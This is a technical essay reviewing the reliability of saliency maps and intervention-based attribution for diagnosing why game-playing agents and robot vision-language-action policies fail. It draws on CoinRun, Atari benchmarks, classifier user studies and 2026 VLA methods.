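An easier precaution is to make the same map for an untrained copy of the policy and disregard whatever appears in both. This may matter because the maps of untrained game-playing networks somewhat resembled human attention.

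### Saturation and the choice of zero

Plain gradients can be zero for a feature that matters, as they were for the coin and the wall. Integrated gradients often avoids this, but it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself appears in the map. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this effect by multiplying a picture, pixel by pixel, by random numbers instead of the gradient. The picture was still visible in the result. When they randomised the upper layers of Inception v3, a classifier, the bird was also still visible in the integrated gradients map, but the signs were unrelated to the original ones. Rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when they kept the signs and stayed high when they took absolute values.

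Atari frames are an especially bad case because most of the screen is black, and black pixels score zero with a black baseline. A map of Breakout will therefore show only the coloured parts of the screen, such as the ball, paddle and bricks, even if the weights are random. This makes the agent appear to attend to sensible things. The information about the policy is in the signs and relative strengths of the scores, and many programs discard the signs before displaying the map.

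The number that represents black also matters for methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose pixel values $x$ run from 0 to 1, and an engineer rescales them to $u = 2x - 1$ and adjusts the network's first layer so that its output is the same as before. The slope with respect to $u$ is half the slope with respect to $x$, so the score of a pixel changes from $x f'(x)$ to

$$u \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} f'(x) = \big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) f'(x).$$

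A black mug, which scored zero before, can now appear bright on the map, and mid-grey pixels now score zero, even though the policy is still the same function of the scene. Integrated gradients avoids this problem if the engineer fixes the baseline as an image, such as a photograph of the empty table, and converts it in the same way as the other images.

### Small changes to the image

Imperceptible changes to an image can also alter its saliency map, according to work by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues cited in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026). Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues that manipulate saliency maps. All of this work concerns classifiers.

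The mechanism is easy to see with one pixel. Let the output be

$$f(x) = -\,\lvert 10(x - 0.5) \rvert,$$

which two ReLU units can compute. At $x = 0.499$ the output is −0.01 and the slope is 10. At $x = 0.501$ the output is again −0.01, but the slope is −10. The change in the pixel is invisible and the output has not moved, yet the signed map has reversed. A deep network has a vast number of such kinks, and an attacker can search for a combination of tiny changes that crosses the ones that matter.

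This can cause trouble even when nobody attacks the kitchen robot, because camera noise makes two photographs of the same scene, taken a moment apart, slightly different. If the maps for those photographs differ about as much as the maps for the old and new tablecloths, the tablecloth comparison means little. An engineer can check this by comparing the maps for a dozen photographs of an unaltered scene. Flickering highlights in game videos may come from the same problem, but they may also reflect real changes in what the agent needs from one frame to the next.

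### Adding the same amount to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret, who devised FullGrad, have also pointed out that a network's logits contain a part with no effect on its probabilities. Add any function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{z_a + g(x)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_a}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_b e^{z_b}} = p_a,$$

so each action keeps its old probability on every possible image. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla z_a$ to $\nabla z_a + \nabla g$. If $g$ is 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel, that corner will probably dominate the map of every action, although the agent plays exactly as it did before.

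Training does little to prevent this. Algorithms such as A2C and PPO adjust the actor through its action probabilities, which do not depend on $g$, and a classifier's usual training objective does not depend on $g$ either. A logit map can therefore be badly misleading without any sign of it in the policy's behaviour. The algebra cannot show how large $g$ tends to be in trained policies.

The remedy is to explain a quantity in which $g$ cancels, such as the difference between two logits or the logarithm of the chosen action's probability:

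$$\nabla \log p_a = \nabla z_a - \sum_b p_b \nabla z_b.$$

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the second term subtracts exactly one $\nabla g$. This map fades when the policy is nearly certain, since the sum is then almost entirely $\nabla z_a$. For a confident policy, the difference between the chosen action's logit and the runner-up's is more informative.

The problem takes another form in other kinds of policy. Q-values predict returns, so a large $g$ would make the predictions wrong, and training would correct it. But Q-values still have a common part, the value of the situation:

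$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

The agent's choice depends only on the advantage $A$, but a gradient map of $Q = V + A$ also includes the gradient of the state value $V$. The map can therefore highlight features that don't affect the choice. A VLA that picks its movements from a fixed list through a softmax can have the same problem, because adding the same image-dependent amount to every logit changes the gradients of the logits but not the movement probabilities. A robot policy that outputs its movement directly avoids this problem, because adding something to the output changes the movement.

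### What completeness leaves open

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and these axioms sound like guarantees. They still do not tell an engineer what will happen if a feature changes further. Let $b$ be the brightness of a tablecloth, and take two small networks that respond to nothing else:

$$f_A(b) = b, \qquad f_B(b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5)$$

In the photograph $b$ is 0.5, and in the black baseline it is 0. Both networks' outputs rise from 0 to 0.5 between the baseline and the photograph, so a complete method has to give brightness a score of 0.5 in both. With a cloth of brightness 0.9 instead, the first network's output rises to 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.1. Since the scores are identical, any rule for interpreting them gives the same answer for both networks, and that answer must be wrong for one of them.

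Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, when the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. In that case, these methods' scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring a model's behaviour, such as how its output responds near the image or whether it uses a spurious feature.

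This is a worst-case result, and trained policies may be better behaved than $f_B$. It does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete, but plain gradients are unreliable for a change as large as a new cloth. With the old cloth as the baseline, the integrated gradients sum exactly to the change in output between the two photographs. But running the policy on both photographs gives the same number with less effort, and also works for a third cloth.

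### Scoring a map by deleting what it marks

Researchers usually measure a map's faithfulness with a deletion test, which removes parts of the image in order of their scores, highest first, and records the policy's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve of output against the amount removed. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a faithful map should give a large area.

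Both tests have to put something in place of the missing parts, and the network may react to the filling itself. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this matters for a classifier of breast MRI scans. The classifier was a transformer, which divides images into patches and combines them through attention layers. They either painted patches in a "black" far darker than anything in the scans, or blocked the patches inside the attention layers so that the network computed its answer without them. These are some of the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better:

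| Order of deletion | Black filling | Patches blocked in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps a separate derivative for each position instead of averaging them. It is clearly better than a random order when patches are blocked, but appears to be no better when they are filled with black, because painting even random patches black did so much damage that a good map had little room to do more.

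In the same study, averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses, using absolute gradients, raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which removed most of its advantage over a random map. Averaging over all of a policy's actions might do just as much damage. However, the classifier was right on only 57% of scans, so the effects may differ in size in other networks. Attention blocking should also be possible in VLAs, because their images pass through attention layers as patches too.

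Remove-and-retrain scores handle unfamiliar images differently. Hooker and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of the images and trained a new classifier on what remained, so that the filling was no longer unfamiliar. Several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings. Later work, which Poolpol and colleagues summarise, found that a fixed filling can distort this kind of evaluation too. For example, the network could still recognise a mug from the shape of the black area that replaced it.

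Another drawback of using remove-and-retrain on policies is that it tests a different network. If the original policy relied on the coin, a policy retrained without coins could use the wall instead and perform just as well. The score would suggest that the coin was unimportant, which is true for the task but not for the original policy. Song and colleagues' test, which covered Sonic's scoreboard with a black rectangle, has the same limitation.

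### Tests on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran a randomisation test and an insertion test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 frames from each game. They compared five perturbation methods and no gradient methods, so the benchmark doesn't directly test gradient maps, but its results are relevant to how far anyone can trust such tests on a policy.

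In the randomisation test, most methods produced maps that depended strongly on the agents' weights. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. Filling the patches with black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the squared changes over all actions, largely fixed the problem.

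There is a simple reason to expect this. Let $\Delta h$ be the change that a blurred patch causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ an output layer with independent random weights of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For $n$ actions, the average squared change in the outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W \Delta h \rVert^2 = n \sigma^2 \lVert \Delta h \rVert^2.$$

With a random output layer, the sum over all actions mostly measures how far the hidden layer moved, and this may be roughly true of a trained output layer too. For a single action, the change can go up or down depending on the weights, and the resemblance disappears.

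The insertion test started from a fully hidden frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. Huber and colleagues hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. They also measured two outputs: the Q-value of the original action, and its advantage, which leaves out the value of the situation. They had chosen each method's settings by how well they did on this kind of test, after trying 4,918 combinations. Even so, no method did well on every version. The results for SARFA, measured by the advantage, are the most striking:

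| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Higher scores are better. SARFA scores above a random map in all four games when the hidden pixels are replaced with black, but below it in all four when they are replaced with noise. The noise results vary so much from frame to frame that the last two columns may not really differ, but SARFA certainly no longer has an advantage.

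These SARFA maps came from covering patches with black. When the team blurred the patches instead, SARFA scored 1.12 in Ms. Pac-Man and 0.73 in Frostbite on the version with noise, but fell to about the level of a random map on the version with black. Each map was faithful to one kind of damage, so it would be surprising if gradient maps, which concern tiny changes, were faithful to every kind.

SARFA was generally best for explaining the advantage, while plain occlusion, which covers patches and records the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, was better for the Q-value itself. None of the SARFA maps examined marked the game score, though maps from the other methods regularly did. The score helps predict the return, but an agent may not need it to choose a move. Anyone who tests a gradient map of a Q-value has to decide whether the map is supposed to explain the Q-value or the advantage.

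Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, did include gradient maps, and applied deletion while the agents were playing. He trained two Breakout agents, one averaging 38 points and the other 380. At every step, he computed a map, deleted the highest-scoring pixels and let the agent act on the damaged frames. He then looked for the smallest deletion that cut performance to 5% of its normal level:

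| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

"Not reached" means not within the tested range of 10%. RISE is a perturbation method that averages the output over thousands of random masks. For policies, these results are more direct evidence than a single-frame test because they are based on the score the agent achieves. But each figure comes from one episode per setting, and some of the curves dip to the threshold once and then climb back. The results also don't include a comparison with randomly chosen pixels.

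Layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first because it removed the ball. In an 84 × 84 frame, 0.5% is about 35 pixels, and nobody can play Breakout without a ball. The method locates the ball precisely, but a person who knew nothing about the agent would have done equally well by pointing at the ball. The test therefore does not show that the method's other scores match what the agent relies on.

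RISE made the agents fail in a less obvious way, by removing a patch of bricks at the upper right while leaving the ball and paddle in view. Helmboldt concludes that the agents used those bricks as a point of reference, but the unfamiliar gap could also have confused them. Deleting a similar patch elsewhere in the wall would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The brick-recolouring experiment of Beylier and colleagues gives his conclusion some support, because their DQN agents also depended on the bricks.

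SmoothGrad's failure may be due more to the test than to the map. It often marked the empty area below the bricks, where deletion has no effect because the area is already black. Helmboldt suggests that the added noise put spots there that misled the agent. But a gradient at an empty pixel can also correctly indicate that the action would change if something bright, such as the ball, appeared there. Deletion only tests the effect of removing things, so it cannot show whether the map is right about this.

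### Stacked frames, memory, cameras and long episodes

Policies have several features that the standard tests for classifiers ignore. Many game-playing agents receive the last four frames together, which lets them see how the ball is moving. The gradient then has a separate map for each frame. Suppose an action score depends on the difference between the newest frame and the one before:

$$f = \sum_p w_p \big(x_{t,p} - x_{t-1,p}\big)$$

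The derivative at pixel $p$ is $w_p$ for the newest frame and $-w_p$ for the older one. Adding the two maps gives zero everywhere, even though the score depends only on these pixels. Rosynski and colleagues saw signs of this in Breakout. The ball's old positions had positive gradients in the older frames, while its current position was surrounded by negative ones, and they warn that overlaying the frames would make the gradients cancel. They therefore show only the newest frame by default, which leaves out any information the agent uses from the older frames. Grad-CAM, by contrast, showed all four positions of the ball at once, but the network merges the frames in its first layer, so the map doesn't show which frame a highlight belongs to.

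An agent with memory can use information from much earlier. If $h_t$ is the state of its memory at step $t$, the influence of a frame from $k$ steps ago on the present logit is

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t-k+1}}{\partial h_{t-k}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial x_{t-k}}.$$

A saliency map of the current frame holds the recurrent state $h_{t-1}$ fixed, so it leaves out the influence of earlier frames. If the policy stored the toy's position before the robot's arm covered the view, the toy can be dark on every later map even if the policy still uses that position. A deletion test on single frames also misses this influence, but deleting the toy from every frame of an episode captures it.

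A similar problem arises when a robot has one camera on its wrist and another above the table. The toy appears in both views and either may be enough, as with the coin and the wall, so masking the toy in one view may change nothing. Scaling each view's map to its own brightest pixel also hides which camera matters more. With integrated gradients, one can sum each view's scores and compare the totals if the baselines are comparable. Every agent in the Atari experiments had a single view, so those experiments cannot show how serious these problems are.

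Small errors also build up over an episode. Suppose that deleting a region makes a policy commit a fatal error on 1% of steps. The region looks unimportant on single frames, but over 500 steps the chance of avoiding every such error is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If the error rate were 0.1% per step, the chance would be about 61%. A difference that is barely visible frame by frame can therefore determine whether a policy usually succeeds or almost never does. When errors are recoverable, deleting a region can change individual actions with little effect on success, since a robot that reaches slightly to the left of a toy can correct itself on the next frame. So a map can accurately describe each action and still highlight the wrong feature as the cause of the policy's failure.

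## Whether a saliency map can identify the feature that broke a policy

When Langosco and colleagues moved the CoinRun coin away from its normal place beside the end wall, their agents usually ran past it. Because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed, this failure is a fair test of whether saliency maps can find a cause. A useful map would help an engineer identify the coin, or whatever the agents were using instead.

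The coin's fixed position in training largely caused the failure, since placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. But even agents trained only with the coin in its fixed position missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so they did not ignore it completely.

The researchers mapped the critic's value estimate by taking its gradient with respect to the pixels. The end wall was at least as bright as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws were sometimes bright too. The signs of the scores were hard to interpret because a buzzsaw could appear to raise the value, so the researchers considered only the size of the scores. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

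A direct test compared the value estimate on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. These results are averages, so the coin could still raise the estimate on some images and lower it on others. But the averages rule out a large, consistent effect, which the saliency maps could not do.

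### A dispute over the coin maps

The same researchers also tried the tools from the 2020 study that blinded a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. On ordinary levels, the tools attributed a higher value estimate to the coin. On levels with moved coins, they generally did not. The combination of detectors that had picked out coins also disappeared, and several other combinations picked out coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

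They then tested the 2020 agent itself on the new levels, and it ran past the coin as their own agents had. Anyone who had seen only the maps from ordinary levels could reasonably have expected it to go after the coin.

A researcher on the 2020 study agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but raised several technical objections to the new maps. The 2020 agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from a later version without the grey squares in the top left corner of the screen, so the comparison changed more than the coin's position.

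The new analysis is also open to the objection that it used the moved-coin levels both to find the main combinations of detectors and to measure their credit. A combination that responds to the coin could still have had some credit, but too little to make the list. Finding the combinations on ordinary levels and then measuring their credit on the moved-coin levels would have settled this.

Even a real fall in credit could happen either because the lower layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place or because the upper layers use that response less. The objector thought both were probably happening.

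He also warned against naming a combination after the images that activate it most. Those images are extreme cases, so coins can appear in nearly all of them even if the combination gives coins only a small weight. One feature in the 2020 study often responded to platforms without buzzsaws, even though all its example images contained one.

These objections weaken the explanation the maps suggested for the failure, but they do not affect the test on 950 images, which used agents trained and tested on the same version of the game.

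### Why maps of training frames may not separate the coin from the wall

On the training levels, the coin and the end wall always appeared together. An invented example shows what this does to a map. Let $c$ be 1 when the coin is visible and $w$ be 1 when the wall is visible, and take two possible value estimates:

$$f_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + w), \qquad f_B = \max(0,\; c + w - 1)$$

In every training frame, the two objects are either both absent or both present. Both functions give 0 when the objects are absent and 1 when they are present, so no amount of training data could distinguish the functions.

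The maps do not distinguish the two functions either. Integrated gradients from an empty frame gives the coin and the wall 0.5 each for both functions. The plain gradients for the coin and the wall are both 0.5 for $f_A$ and both 1 for $f_B$, but the maps look identical once each is divided by its largest value, as Langosco and colleagues did. Masking either object lowers $f_A$ by 0.5 and $f_B$ by 1, and the same rescaling removes this difference.

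When the coin is moved away from the wall, so that a frame contains the coin alone, critic $f_A$ outputs 0.5 and critic $f_B$ outputs 0, even though their maps matched on every training frame. The maps were accurate for those frames, but the engineer needed to know about a frame that was not in the training data.

Mapping the failed frame helps with this, but if the agent ignores the moved coin, the coin will be dark, along with most of the screen. An engineer who looks for the cause in the bright regions will find the wall, a platform or an enemy. The engineer will notice that the coin should be bright only if they already know that it matters to the task.

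### Whether people find a fault they do not suspect

The researchers in the hint-pixel experiment knew what to look for because they had planted the fault themselves, but an engineer with a broken robot may have no idea. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the engineer's situation, using image classifiers rather than policies.

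In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a small hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to images the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They called a classifier faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

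They then made maps of tagged images and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marks only the tag. A faulty classifier's map should resemble the ideal map, and a sound classifier's should not:

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty | Hand X-rays, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
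| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about as clearly when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier depended on it. Areas that are dark in both the real and the ideal map may raise all of the similarity scores, but that would not explain why the faulty and sound classifiers have such similar scores. If maps of policies behave the same way, a new tablecloth that appears bright on a map is weak evidence that it affected the arm's movement, because a conspicuous pattern may appear bright even when the policy ignores it.

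None of the methods reliably showed that the model relied on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew that it did. A change in lighting or camera focus might be just as hard to find, because it has no outline for a map to highlight.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from faulty and sound classifiers on images without the cue, to imitate an engineer who has no image containing it. For the hospital tag, the similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was 0.64 to 0.75. They infer that the maps would not reveal the fault. The lower figures do not support this very well, since by their rule of thumb a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means only weak similarity. A better reason for pessimism is that an engineer usually has no sound copy of the network for comparison.

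Their experiment with 200 people is more direct. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and only some of them had heard beforehand about possible spurious cues. One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw scores from TCAV, which measures a class's sensitivity to a concept that the user defines with example images. A further group saw the most influential training images, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. These are the median ratings:

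| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning. Their median rating for the faulty classifier was 3, the middle of the scale, so they were less confident in it but did not reject it. One-point differences should be read with caution, because warned people who saw only predictions rated the faulty classifier higher than the sound one. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the faulty classifier a median rating below 3.

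*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation by how well they reveal an unknown spurious correlation, and argues that some may be effective.

An engineer with a failed robot run has an advantage over these participants because the failed images already contain the changed feature. But they may not contain the feature the policy relied on. For example, the arm may have learned to find the toy by its contrast with the old tablecloth, which is missing from every failed frame.

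Peng and colleagues asked 20 people to identify why a policy failed in 12 tasks across three simulated settings: moving to a coloured goal, unlocking a door to reach a goal, and placing objects with a robot arm. The cause might be a changed colour or shape, a new distractor, or something outside the list of options, such as a changed location. Participants watched the failed run and named the object and property they thought had caused the failure. They then saw a counterfactual demonstration, in which the policy succeeds after a small edit to the scene, and answered again.

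Participants' answers were significantly more accurate after the demonstration in all three settings. The improvement was largest for the robot arm, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. In a pilot with five people and no demonstrations, nobody identified the task-relevant properties more often than chance.

None of the conditions in this study used saliency maps, so the study cannot show whether a map would have helped. The counterfactual demonstration is also a very strong hint, because the search for the right edit has already isolated the feature that broke the policy. If the policy succeeds with a ceramic mug and fails with a glass one, with everything else the same, a person only has to spot the difference between two scenes.

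The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain. Peng and colleagues call the design between-subjects, which would mean that different people saw the two conditions, but in their procedure each person answered before and after the demonstration. Practice could account for some of the gain. They also analyzed the 240 responses as if they were independent, although each person gave 12.

### Masking many regions at once

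Methods from 2026 measure the effect of interventions instead of taking gradients. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, propose the Interventional Significance Score for VLAs. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the unaltered image $x$ and record its action $a(x)$.
2. Draw a random mask on a coarse 7 × 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability $p$, and blur the image wherever the mask removes a cell.
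3. Run the policy on the blurred image $\tilde{x}_k$ and record the squared change in the action.
4. Repeat with $N$ masks, then give each region $i$ the sum of the changes from the masks that blurred it, divided by the number of such masks to expect.

In symbols, with $m_i^{(k)} = 1$ when mask $k$ keeps region $i$ and 0 when it blurs it,

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(1 - m_i^{(k)}\big)\, \lVert a(\tilde{x}_k) - a(x) \rVert^2$$

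Zhang and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the expected change in the action when region $i$ is blurred and the other regions are blurred at random. They use 100 masks and $p = 0.3$, so a typical mask blurs about 70% of the image.

Blurring many regions together can reveal features that single masks miss. For the policy whose output stays at 1 as long as either the coin or the wall is visible, masking one object at a time gave both objects a score of zero. If blurring an object removes it, the output changes only when a mask blurs both. Among the masks that blur the coin, 70% also blur the wall, so the coin scores 0.7. The wall scores 0.7 for the same reason.

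In the same example, a patch of empty sky has no effect on the policy but scores 0.49, because 49% of the masks that blur it also blur both the coin and the wall. The scores are therefore useful only for ranking regions, and chance affects the ranking too. With 100 masks, each region is blurred about 70 times, give or take 5, so the scores of two regions with no effect can differ by several per cent.

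The method rests on an assumption about the policy's output. Zhang and colleagues want to measure how far a mask changes the whole distribution of possible actions. If that distribution is a single bell curve with a fixed spread $\sigma$, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution for the blurred image is

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert \mu(x) - \mu(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average action, so the squared change in the action is enough. The assumption fails when a robot could sensibly go either left or right around an obstacle. A small change to the image might switch it from one route to the other, and the score would be large although both routes work.

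A second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, summarises the map in one number. It is the share of the highest-scoring regions that lie on things irrelevant to the task:

$$\text{NMR}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lvert H_k \cap \Omega_{\text{nuis}} \rvert}{\lvert H_k \rvert}\right]$$

$H_k$ is the set of top-scoring regions at a cutoff of $k$ per cent, and $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$ includes walls, reflections and distractor objects. A simulator can supply the exact boundaries of $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$, but on a real robot a segmentation model has to estimate them, and its errors affect the ratio.

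Zhang and colleagues count table surfaces as physical support for the task, not as a nuisance, and the kitchen robot's tablecloth would probably fall into the same category. A policy that depended heavily on the tablecloth could then have an excellent ratio.

In a test on π0.5, the ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with success across 41 simulated tasks, 18 of them from the model's training data. Each task was run 25 times under each of five random seeds. Tasks where the actions depended more on irrelevant regions tended to fail more often, and the ratio accounted for about 59% of the variation in success. This correlation was the strongest from five cutoffs, and the plot treats the five seeds for a task as separate points, although success on the training tasks hardly varied between seeds.

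The correlation compares tasks, which differ in many other ways. π0.5 succeeded in 59% of runs on the training tasks and 24% on the new ones. An unfamiliar task might both lower success and make the actions react to everything in view, even if the background didn't cause the failures. The policy never succeeded at three of the training tasks, including putting a ring on a square peg, perhaps because they demand more precision than it has. Showing that the ratio predicts how much a changed feature lowers success would require varying the scene while keeping the task the same.

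Another of their experiments did vary the scene, altering the irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes by changing textures, warping shapes or blurring patches. They then compared the change in each map with the change in the action. For the texture changes, which most resemble a new background, the correlation was 0.78 for their score and 0.64 for attention weights. This is good evidence that the map changes when the policy's action does, but the experiment did not test whether the map marks the region responsible.

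The full method takes 5.18 seconds per image, compared with 0.079 seconds for one ordinary pass, so it is better suited to investigating a failure afterward than to monitoring during a run.

### Running the episode again

Kim and Park (2026, *IMPACT-VLA*) let the simulated robot continue the task after each intervention and measure whether it succeeds, instead of measuring the change in its action. They study OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time.

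The method divides a successful run into three to six phases, split where the robot's pattern of movement changes. The policy has four inputs: a camera facing the scene, a camera on the wrist, the robot's own position, and the written instruction. Each input in each phase forms a block, such as "wrist camera, second phase". To remove a block, the method replaces that input throughout the phase with an average image, an average position or an empty instruction, and reruns the task from the start. Removing a block may change where the robot goes, and the policy then receives new images from there.

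Let $V(S)$ be the success rate when the policy receives only the blocks in the set $S$. The importance of a block $b$ is its Shapley value,

$$\phi_b = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{B} \setminus \{b\}} \frac{\lvert S \rvert!\,(n - \lvert S \rvert - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{b\}) - V(S)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of all $n$ blocks. This is the gain in success from adding the block, averaged over every order in which one could add the blocks. With up to 24 blocks there are far too many orders to try, so Kim and Park sample 128.

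They checked the rankings on 30 tasks with deletion and insertion tests, but scored them by completed tasks instead of by the policy's output. Higher is better in both columns, because deletion here measures the success lost:

| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when one block is removed | 0.780 | 0.017 |
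| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking by the immediate change in the action is close to what a perturbation map does. This ranking is much better than chance, but it missed information that the robot needed to finish the task. The Shapley values did better than this ranking on both tests, by a statistically clear margin. On deletion, they had no clear advantage over removing one block at a time and rerunning the task. Much of the benefit may therefore come from running the task to the end, and less from the averaging. The insertion scores are low for every method because the robot seldom succeeds with only five blocks.

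Two further results show why a map of one moment can mislead. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to another. Kim and Park also looked at pairs of blocks that seemed to do overlapping jobs, where losing the earlier block had pushed the arm off its usual path. In 62.5% of these cases, the later block helped to rescue the task although the arm did not return to that path, so a large change in movement doesn't necessarily mean failure.

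The method treats each camera's image as a single unit, so it cannot identify one object in the scene, such as a tablecloth, as the cause of a failure. It also explains what a successful run needed, which may differ from what broke a failed one. But the same calculation works with other units, and an engineer could use changed features of the scene as the units instead.

### Testing the scene itself

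Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot picks up a toy in 90% of runs in its training scene. In its new home it succeeds in only 30%, and two things have changed: the background is new, and a second toy lies nearby as a distractor. The engineer recreates all four combinations and measures success:

| | No distractor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| **Old background** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **New background** | 0.85 | 0.30 |

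The total loss is 0.60. The new background alone costs 0.05 and the distractor alone costs 0.10, which leaves 0.45 that appears only when both are present. Shapley values divide the whole loss by averaging over the two orders in which the changes could arrive:

$$\phi_{\text{background}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.90 - 0.85) + (0.80 - 0.30)\big] = 0.275$$

$$\phi_{\text{distractor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.90 - 0.80) + (0.85 - 0.30)\big] = 0.325$$

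Each feature's share is the drop in success it causes alone plus half of the 0.45. The shares add up to 0.60, but neither equals the gain from repairing that feature. Restoring the old background raises success from 0.30 to 0.80, a gain of 0.50, and removing the distractor instead raises it to 0.85, a gain of 0.55. An engineer who only wants the robot to work again can use the table and ignore the shares.

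Comparing the two features also takes many runs. The two shares differ by $0.85 - 0.80 = 0.05$. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of that difference is about 0.054, so the engineer could not tell which feature was more to blame. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 460 runs in each of those two conditions. But 100 runs per condition would be enough to show the much larger effect, that the two changes are far worse together.

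No map of a single frame can supply these numbers, because a map divides up an output of the network, such as a movement in centimetres, while the table counts completed tasks. Suppose that the new background and the distractor each pull the gripper 1 cm to the left, and that the gripper can still grasp the toy from 1.5 cm away. Either change alone is harmless, but together they put the gripper 2 cm off and the grasp fails. If the gripper had stickier pads that looked the same but let it grasp from 2.5 cm away, the grasp would succeed even with both changes. The policy and the image are identical with either set of pads, so every map is identical too, even though the success rates differ.

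A map can still save work by suggesting what to test. Five changed features have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, which is too many to run 100 times each. The engineer can map some failed frames, pick the changed feature that comes out brightest, and restore it. If success does not recover, the engineer can try the next brightest. A poor map makes this search longer but does not lead to a wrong diagnosis, because the engineer judges each feature by the robot's success rate.

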